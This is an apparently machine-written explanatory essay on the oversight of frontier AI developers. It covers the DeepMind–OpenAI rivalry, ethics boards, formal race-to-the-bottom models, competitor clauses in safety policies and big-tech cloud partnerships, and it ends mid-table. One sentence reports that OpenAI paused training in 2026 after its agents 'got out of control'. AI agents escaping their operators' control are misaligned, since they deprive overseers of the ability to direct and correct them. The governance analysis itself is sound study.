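# Oversight and regulation of frontier AI developers after the DeepMind and OpenAI rivalry

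## How did the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI raise the question of oversight?

Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models among the most capable of their time. Oversight of these companies is any arrangement that lets someone other than the people building a model learn what those people are doing, question it and change it. A company's board, an auditor, a regulator or a court can provide oversight.

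Much of the debate over who should oversee AI goes back to two companies. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in California in 2015. Both groups wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that a person can, and both thought it unwise to leave such a machine to one profit-seeking company. But DeepMind came to depend on Google, and OpenAI on Microsoft. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, told their story in the 2024 book *Supremacy*. She told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that she would have called the book *Governance* if anyone bought books with that title.

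### DeepMind's sale and its ethics board

DeepMind started with about £2 million, most of it from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis told his staff that the company would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) traces his change of mind to an auction in late 2012, in which Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor, and two of his students. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early. A small company could not compete for researchers at such prices, so Hassabis decided to sell.

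DeepMind's founders would sell only if the buyer agreed not to put the company's technology to military use and to have an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $650 million. The public learned of the board from a leak reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) on the day the sale became known.

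On paper, the ethics board had a good deal of power. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in the magazine *1843*, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which London barristers had drafted before the sale. It would give the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever that technology came into being. This description rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deal, but if it is right, Google could not simply take control of the most valuable technology it had acquired.

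The same terms gave the board control only once AGI existed, which left it little to do before then, and Hodson mentions no test for deciding when AGI exists. A different source told Hodson that all three founders had seats, so the board included people it was meant to oversee. Outsiders could not judge any of this, because DeepMind refused to name the members, say what they discussed or confirm that they had officially met. The only answer about the board recorded in the Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after the sale, came from Hassabis, who said in January 2016 that the board had convened and that its purpose so far was to educate its own members.

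The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the silence to The Guardian, saying that a body concerned with long-term dangers should put quality before speed and that he knew of no other small company that had obtained such a mechanism from a large buyer. This is a fair defence of slowness but a weaker one of secrecy, because DeepMind showed elsewhere that it could be more open. For its work with British hospitals, it set up a separate panel with public members, who were unpaid, planned an annual statement and were free to criticise the company. The panel was weak in another way, because the parent company could move the business it covered. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, DeepMind's health team moved into it, and the panel closed.

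### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX. No public account describes another meeting. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind and lost his say in the company when Google bought it. He had also recently fallen out with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. Metz and colleagues, drawing on people who were there, report that at Musk's birthday party that July, Page argued that machines and humans would compete and the best would win, and called Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans. Musk gave a similar account under oath eleven years later, saying that Page thought human extinction acceptable so long as AI survived, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026).

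Nobody has reported an agreement from the meeting. Within months, Musk and another guest, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, were backing a competitor. Musk had dinner with several researchers and Altman, who then ran a start-up incubator, and OpenAI launched in late 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Hassabis took this as a betrayal. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in his 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, that Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans at the meeting and then used them against him. A LessWrong *Book review* quotes the passage.

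The accusation is hard to confirm because Musk already had a motive and some knowledge of DeepMind's work that did not come from the board. He had quarrelled with Page before the meeting, and Olson points out that he had already seen some of the work as an investor.

The personal quarrel between Hassabis and Musk reflected a real disagreement about safety. Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into one team, a plan that people sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. A single project has no competitor forcing its pace, but its safety depends heavily on its owner, and Google owned DeepMind. Musk wanted a counterweight that no large company controlled, which would reduce the dependence on one owner but create a race. Neither man had a way to keep the benefit of his own plan while avoiding its drawback.

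### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

DeepMind's founders wanted more than the board. They spent years trying to turn the company into what they called a "global interest corporation", something close to a nonprofit, overseen by an ethics board of eminent outsiders. Olson told Hendrix that they approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, and that some of the people they asked agreed to serve. Hassabis and Suleyman also persuaded Hoffman, by then an OpenAI backer, to pledge $1 billion. Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation from Google for three years, according to Mallaby's book as summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

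Olson writes in *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation* that Google at one stage agreed to let DeepMind go, but then changed its mind. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. The founders had argued that no single company should control technology this powerful, according to The Verge Today's summary of Olson's original report for *The Wall Street Journal*.

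DeepMind's accounts show how weak its position was. According to Hodson, it lost £282 million in 2017 and spent £200 million on staff alone, while billing other companies in the group only £54 million. Hoffman's billion dollars would have covered roughly three years of losses at that rate, and the cost of research was rising. The founders did have the loyalty of their researchers, whom Google did not want to lose to Facebook. That loyalty gave them freedom in daily work but was not enough to get their sole shareholder to agree to a new legal form.

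The condition on military use did not last either. According to the LessWrong post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Google agreed in 2026 to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

### OpenAI turns to Microsoft

OpenAI faced the same costs as DeepMind, but it had no parent company and relied on donors, including Musk, who gave $38 million in its first years. In 2017 Musk asked for a majority of the equity in a restructured OpenAI and the right to choose most of its board, according to trial testimony collected in R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). He also proposed merging OpenAI with his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and in February 2018 he announced he was leaving.

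Altman needed money quickly, so in 2019 OpenAI formed a for-profit company under the nonprofit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept formal control, which it used to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within days.

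Some of OpenAI's own researchers thought the Microsoft deal had made the company too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's work on language models, went to the board with others to have Altman removed. When that failed they left, and in 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, with the aim of building AI under tighter controls. Two years later Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Anthropic's founders, like OpenAI's, started their company because they distrusted the people in charge of an existing laboratory, and it ended up taking money from large technology companies, as OpenAI and DeepMind had.

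Musk later sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. In May 2026, an Oakland jury took two hours to find that he had filed too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), and the judge dismissed his claims. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) points out that the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission. The trial did put much of the founders' history on record under oath, though the people testifying had a great deal to gain from their own versions of it.

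### ChatGPT and the merger of 2023

Until late 2022 the rivalry was mostly about research and recruits. Google had a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) called LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year 100 million people were using it every week. Google rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard, and three months after ChatGPT's release Google's shares had fallen 11%.

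In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI group, in a single unit under Hassabis. This put him in charge of building Google's frontier models two years after the company had refused to let him leave. OpenAI has since come under pressure from Google as well. Mallaby told Axios that Google's Gemini model led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red" at the end of 2025.

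### What the two books rest on

*Supremacy* and *The Infinity Machine* agree on most of the events above but differ in emphasis, and partly in whom the writers talked to. For *Supremacy*, Olson interviewed former staff of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the secret plan for independence was one of her reasons for writing. She concludes that the founders meant well, but that the cost of computing drew them into companies that seek profit and growth, and that the ethics boards were "a whitewash". In her netwars review, Wendy Grossman reads the book as the story of two men who fought the influence of money and lost.

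Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog, and also spoke to collaborators and critics, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* notes. This makes him the better source on what Hassabis wanted and felt, but a weaker one on whether Hassabis is right about his rivals. Mallaby also sees an advantage in the outcome that Olson laments, because Google's money lets DeepMind's scientists work without worrying much about revenue.

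In a chapter of Mallaby's book that the magazine *Colossus* published in full, and that *williamkiely's shortform* quotes, Hassabis says of his negotiations with Google that "even if you have a governance board, it probably wouldn't do the right thing" in a crisis. He has the same doubt about safety charters, because nobody can write clear rules years in advance. Hassabis has first-hand experience of the problem, but he also has a reason to say this, since he failed to get the board he wanted and stayed at Google anyway. His evidence also comes from a board that met in secret and, as far as outsiders know, never had to decide anything. A board with public members and a power it could use now might do better.

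### Three distinctions

Oversight can come from inside a company, as with DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI's nonprofit board, or from outside it. Insiders see the most, but they rely on the company for their information and often for their seats. A regulator or court doesn't depend on the company in these ways, but it can examine only what the law or the company allows. By 2026 Hassabis himself was calling for a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

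Rules can also apply before or after harm occurs. A company may have a duty to test a model before release, or it may be liable, meaning it must pay for damage after the fact. The prospect of paying may also change what the company does beforehand. Early rules require someone to predict the danger, but later ones are of little use if the damage is too large for anyone to repair or pay for.

The last distinction is between voluntary measures, which a company can drop when it likes, and binding ones, which someone else can enforce. DeepMind's agreement with Google falls between the two. It was a contract that bound both parties, but the public could neither read nor enforce it.

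### Why training compute decides who is covered

A law on frontier developers has to say who they are. Most legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For the usual kind of language model a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so this model would fall under its stricter duties. California's 2025 law has a threshold of 10²⁶, so it would not cover this model.

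Compute is attractive as a threshold because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The main objection is that compute measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. Better methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations each year. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers with little compute, or improve results by letting a model work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. A fixed threshold therefore catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Supporters mostly accept this and treat compute as a first filter, to be combined with capability tests or a company's revenue.

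Besides Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies such laws aim at now include Anthropic, Meta, Musk's xAI and Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Their finances differ considerably. Axios reported in March that OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026 while preparing to sell shares to the public. Google, by contrast, pays for DeepMind's work largely out of its cash flow.

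## Does competition lead developers to take more risk?

The usual argument for a single AI project, the kind Hassabis favoured, is that rivals rush each other into taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a short mathematical model, which much of the later theory builds on or disputes.

### The race model

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

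A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity, which measures how much the team minds a rival's safe success. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the second team expects s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

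s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply s > Δ/e

The leader wants to win with as much safety as it can, so it picks

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 when e = 1, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. When e = 0.5, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. When e = 0.2, its safety is 1 and the chance is zero. The leader would prefer complete safety in every case and gives some up only because the other team could otherwise overtake it.

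### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also let the number of teams and their knowledge vary. Each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more in the race than cutting corners. For e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
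| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. There is an exception when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Information about rivals can, surprisingly, increase risk, which is a problem for oversight based on openness. Teams that know nothing about capabilities choose the same cautious level of safety in every situation, while teams that can see a close rival cut their precautions sharply. But this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a model of two states building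 a dangerous technology. A parameter m sets how decisive a lead is. A score advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1 and an 88% chance when m = 10. When states know each other's capability, they take more precautions if they are far apart and fewer if they are close. The first effect is larger unless the race is very decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

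Openness looks even better if developers can react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they will advance the technology only up to a limit. If the news travels slowly enough, they may race until disaster comes. But faster news can also do harm when the firms only partly trust each other, because each is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

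In a later model by the same two economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and resume. When moving ahead of safety research carries little danger, racing is the only stable outcome of the type they study. When the danger is high, only mutual restraint is stable, and at levels in between, either can happen. A firm that can hide its best models for a while is more tempted to abandon restraint, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy is therefore a hazard in this model, which is the reverse of the 2013 result.

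### How much of the hurry comes from rivals?

A company in a race may hurry for reasons that have little to do with winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates three of them. Each laboratory in his model decides how much computing power to put into making its AI more capable. A catastrophe would wipe out the value of every laboratory, and arriving earlier improves the odds of winning a commercial prize. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated danger by at least

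N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With Gan's numbers for three laboratories, the threshold is about 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and competition for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. If all three laboratories followed one rule that maximised their joint payoff, the threshold would be 0.25% a month.

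In this scenario, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. The chance of catastrophe is 53% when two laboratories race and 81% when four or five do.

These percentages are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that the laboratories would race at the speed he had assumed, which guaranteed that the contest would look important. The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on the order of the calculation. It is about 91% if Gan removes the contest first, but 39% if he first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds.

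He also finds that a rule requiring every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The chance would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by racing faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a related choice, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, they keep racing even though they expect to lose, on average, from reaching AGI.

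### When safety pays

None of these models includes customers who might refuse a dangerous product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that such customers matter a good deal in most industries. A company has good commercial reasons to make its products safe if buyers can tell how safe they are, failures damage its reputation, courts or regulators make it pay for harm, and it expects to be in business long enough for these things to matter.

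Askell and colleagues doubt that these incentives are strong enough for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, much as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. For example, a car with faulty brakes can hit a pedestrian, and the maker will spend too little on preventing this unless the law makes it pay for the injuries.

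The risk of exposure can offset the advantage of ignoring safety, though. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and lose all its customers. If ignoring safety makes a team one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, the team gets 60% of the market instead of 50%. Leaving aside any prize for winning the race, a one-in-six chance of exposure is enough to cancel that gain. That chance is easy to reach if outsiders can examine the product, but hard to reach if they learn only what the developer tells them.

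Askell and colleagues also question how valuable it is to be first. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the race may have no end, so the leader would have to keep working to stay ahead. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, developers are under little pressure to cut corners.

### An experiment with people

Most of the evidence so far is theoretical, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how 338 people recruited online behaved. Each played a company developing a technology in a race against one other participant. In every round, a safe choice moved the player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending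 after each round. The player who got furthest won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback, which was more likely the more often they had chosen unsafely. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a 90% maximum risk were about as reckless as those facing 60%. A separate measure of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. When the two players were level and the participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one.

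The finding in the title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafely more often, but the statistical support for this depends on which other factors the analysis includes, and the pattern changes with the player's own previous move. The researchers looked for these effects only after their first predictions had failed. Theoretical models also disagree about laggards. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, a laggard that is not very capable avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

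The experiment also cannot show that people would have been more careful without a rival, because everyone had one. It also differs from AI development in that a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the fear about AI is that a disaster would hurt everyone.

### Competitor clauses and the pause pledge

Some developers have made their safety commitments depend partly on what their rivals do. These commitments appear in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment, and it would have to stay more protective than the other developer. In its Frontier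 Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

There is a reasonable case for such clauses, because one developer's safeguards protect the public less if anyone can get the same dangerous capability from another company. But each company judges for itself whether the condition holds, and a single careless developer could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

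Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier policy had set out capability levels and the protections each one required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and it included a commitment to pause if the protections were not ready. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, once a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would stop training it unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Version 3.0 replaced this binary trigger with more flexible responses.

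Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the product of more than two years' experience with the policy. Its other explanations were mostly about rivals. In the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

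Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remains in Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July. Under the new approach, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where a developer can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

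The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now put no value on any developer's safety promises. Anthropic's account of its motives is plausible, partly because it is unflattering. But a company would rather blame its rivals than say a pause would cost it revenue.

In Gan's model, when one laboratory holds back, its rivals slow down only partway, so restraint by one achieves much less than a rule for all. That restraint still lowers the risk in the model, but Anthropic argues that pausing alone could raise it. They disagree because Gan assumes that all laboratories are alike, whereas Anthropic believes it does safety research that less careful developers would not replace. If those developers ignore that research anyway, most of Anthropic's argument for staying in the race fails.

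### Shorter testing

News reports suggest that competition has already led OpenAI to shorten its safety testing. In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

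The reply has some merit, because an automated test can cover in a day what once took people weeks. But automation helps little with dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, which people find by spending time with a model. The reports are good evidence that some tests got shorter, but they come mostly from unnamed sources at one company, so they are poor evidence about the industry as a whole.

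Some developer behaviour does not fit the simplest race model. In 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training after its agents got out of control, although no agreement required its rivals to pause too.

### What rivals are good for

Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the weaknesses they found. A company without rivals would have no competitor with the skill and motive to do this. Its customers could not move to a safer product, and researchers who distrusted its management could not leave for another frontier laboratory, the way Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

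A monopoly would not necessarily be careful either. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how far a single firm would push the technology if it cared only about its own profits. The firm stops when the extra profit no longer outweighs the extra danger to itself, which may be well past the point the public would choose. Under their assumptions, two competing firms always go at least that far, so competition never makes the technology safer. But the model does not allow firms to expose each other's mistakes, and it leaves out what a monopolist might do with its power. A company with sole control of AGI could gain great influence over an economy and its government, even if the technology worked perfectly.

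Merging developers therefore has the same drawback as Hassabis's single project, because both depend on one owner. Rules that slow everyone down may partly share this drawback. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading firms.

### Telling a race from ordinary haste

A company with no rivals may also rush. Its investors want revenue, computing power is expensive, and its engineers want to see their work in use. Gan's formula represents these pressures as the discount rate, which would remain even without competitors. Shorter testing alone therefore does not prove that companies are racing each other.

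Timing can help distinguish a race effect from ordinary haste. A race effect should show up as shorter tests or earlier launches when a rival is about to release something, whereas ordinary haste should follow the company's own budget and sales plans. Google's rush to release Bard after ChatGPT looks like a race effect, but ChatGPT also revealed how many people wanted a chatbot, which would have led a monopolist to hurry too.

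A better comparison is between a developer's testing when its lead is large and when it is small. If rivalry shortens testing, the same company should test for longer when it is well ahead and on products that nobody else offers. It should also slow down when a close competitor stops. Ordinary haste would not explain these changes. The comparison should measure what the tests covered as well as how many days they took, because automation can shorten testing without reducing its coverage.

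Internal records from the time of a release would be more direct evidence, since they would show whether managers who shortened a test were discussing a rival's launch or their own finances. Lawsuits have made some of OpenAI's early correspondence public, but developers seldom publish how they decided a particular model had been tested enough.

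## How do ties with large technology companies affect oversight?

Most frontier developers rely on a larger company for money and computing power. A cloud partner is a large technology company that rents computing power to a developer and usually invests in it too. It often learns things about the developer that no regulator knows. It can see how much computing power the developer uses, and its contract may also give it access to revenue figures, training methods and unreleased models. This access helps it notice problems, but it also makes money when the developer grows, so it has a reason not to look for them too closely.

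### Owned, financed or supplied

Some developers are part of a larger company. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, Meta runs its own laboratory, and xAI merged in 2026 with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. An owner can replace the developer's managers, cut its budget or cancel a model, which gives it more control than any contract could. But this control stays inside one company, so Google could refuse when DeepMind's founders wanted an independent board with real power.

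OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies with their own boards, but they depend on large technology companies for investment and cloud computing. Because they are separate, some of their finances are public. Microsoft explains in its annual report that accounting rules treat OpenAI as a "related party" because of the size of Microsoft's stake, so Microsoft has to disclose how much revenue it gets from OpenAI. Google's group accounts leave out payments between Google and DeepMind, as group accounts always do for payments within a group, but DeepMind's separate British accounts have shown some of them.

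OpenAI and Anthropic have also turned for money to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Two months later, it promised up to $10 billion to Anthropic. Nvidia sells to nearly every frontier developer, so it gains when they spend faster, regardless of which one is ahead. It also sees less of a developer's work than a cloud company does, because it usually sells the chips and others run them. Its investments therefore add to the pressure to grow and bring little scrutiny.

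### What the contracts contain

The best evidence on cloud partnerships comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports the staff's findings. To protect business secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term, so readers can't always tell which company holds a given right.

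A large shareholder could restrain a reckless developer, because a disaster would damage its investment. But Amazon and Google held shares in Anthropic without votes, according to press reports that the FTC staff cite, so they had a financial interest but no formal say. The partnerships also reportedly gave cloud partners a share of the developers' revenue. A share of revenue gives a partner less reason to restrain a developer than equity does, because a scandal can lower the company's value without reducing its sales.

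The contracts also required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. The staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it may reduce the investor's potential losses. One partner noted internally that if its developer defaulted, it could resell the computing equipment or use it itself. If investors risk less money, they have less reason to supervise developers.

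Control over computing supply is in principle a cloud partner's strongest power over a developer, since a developer without chips cannot train anything. Switching providers is slow and expensive. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out the AI chips they design rather than selling them. A developer would therefore have to take a threat to withhold computing power seriously. The staff describe no case of a partner making such a threat for safety reasons, and a partner could just as easily make one to get better commercial terms.

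A contract clause required at least one developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, and barred it from releasing a new model on its own before launching it there. A second company therefore takes part in every release, and its staff might catch a problem. But the clause is meant to let both companies sell the model at the same time, and it could hinder a cautious release in which the developer first offers a risky model to a small group of its own customers.

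At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a right to consult with the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, later sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. These rights come closest to oversight, because someone outside the developer learns what it plans and can object. But nothing obliges the cloud company to tell anyone else, and the documents show cloud companies using the information for business. One described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for the computing equipment that AI would need.

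**Early access to models.** Several contracts gave the cloud partner access to the developer's models and methods, and at least one let the companies place engineers in each other's teams. Engineers who work with a model every day are likely to notice if it behaves dangerously, but they also take what they learn back to their own employer. One company called embedded staff "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology, and another planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

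OpenAI and Microsoft tried to turn early access into a safety check by setting up a joint deployment safety board to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first but later confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

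A partner's rights can also weaken the developer's own board, because the power to dismiss a chief executive is much weaker if he can continue the same work at the partner company. During the dispute over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft also had the computing power and the data, and it was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff.

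Among a large technology company's ties to an AI developer, only consultation and information rights clearly add a check on the developer. Equity might add one if it came with voting rights, and early access might if the company reported what it found. Revenue shares and spending commitments mostly push the developer to grow.

### The dissenting commissioners

All five FTC commissioners voted to let the staff publish the study, but two objected to its last main section, on possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. The staff had partly conceded this by writing that analyzing competitive effects was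 beyond the study's scope.

Ferguson did not object to the account of the contracts, which he thought the public deserved to have, but he did not defend the partnerships either. He warned that hasty regulation could stifle AI or drive it abroad, but also that the FTC must stop large technology companies from using control of AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and also worried that contracts between cloud companies and developers might contain design requirements that restrict what users can say. She offered no example. In effect, she treats a cloud contract as a kind of private regulation, and that idea applies beyond free speech. A cloud company could also write safety tests into the contract, and users would have as little say over those as over limits on speech.

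### Microsoft and OpenAI since 2025

Microsoft's 2019 contract made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, the relationship became tense as OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could supply. OpenAI then joined the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project.

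Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025 after almost a year of difficult talks. OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft was no longer the exclusive cloud provider but kept commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $81.3B revenue* (2026). The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI must keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, and can work with other cloud companies, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026).

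Microsoft's stake has shrunk while its income from OpenAI has grown. The June figures below come from Microsoft's annual report, and the September figures from its quarterly filing of 28 October, as Infobae reported them.

| | Microsoft's stake | Revenue from OpenAI | Owed by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the October 2025 agreement | about 27% | | |
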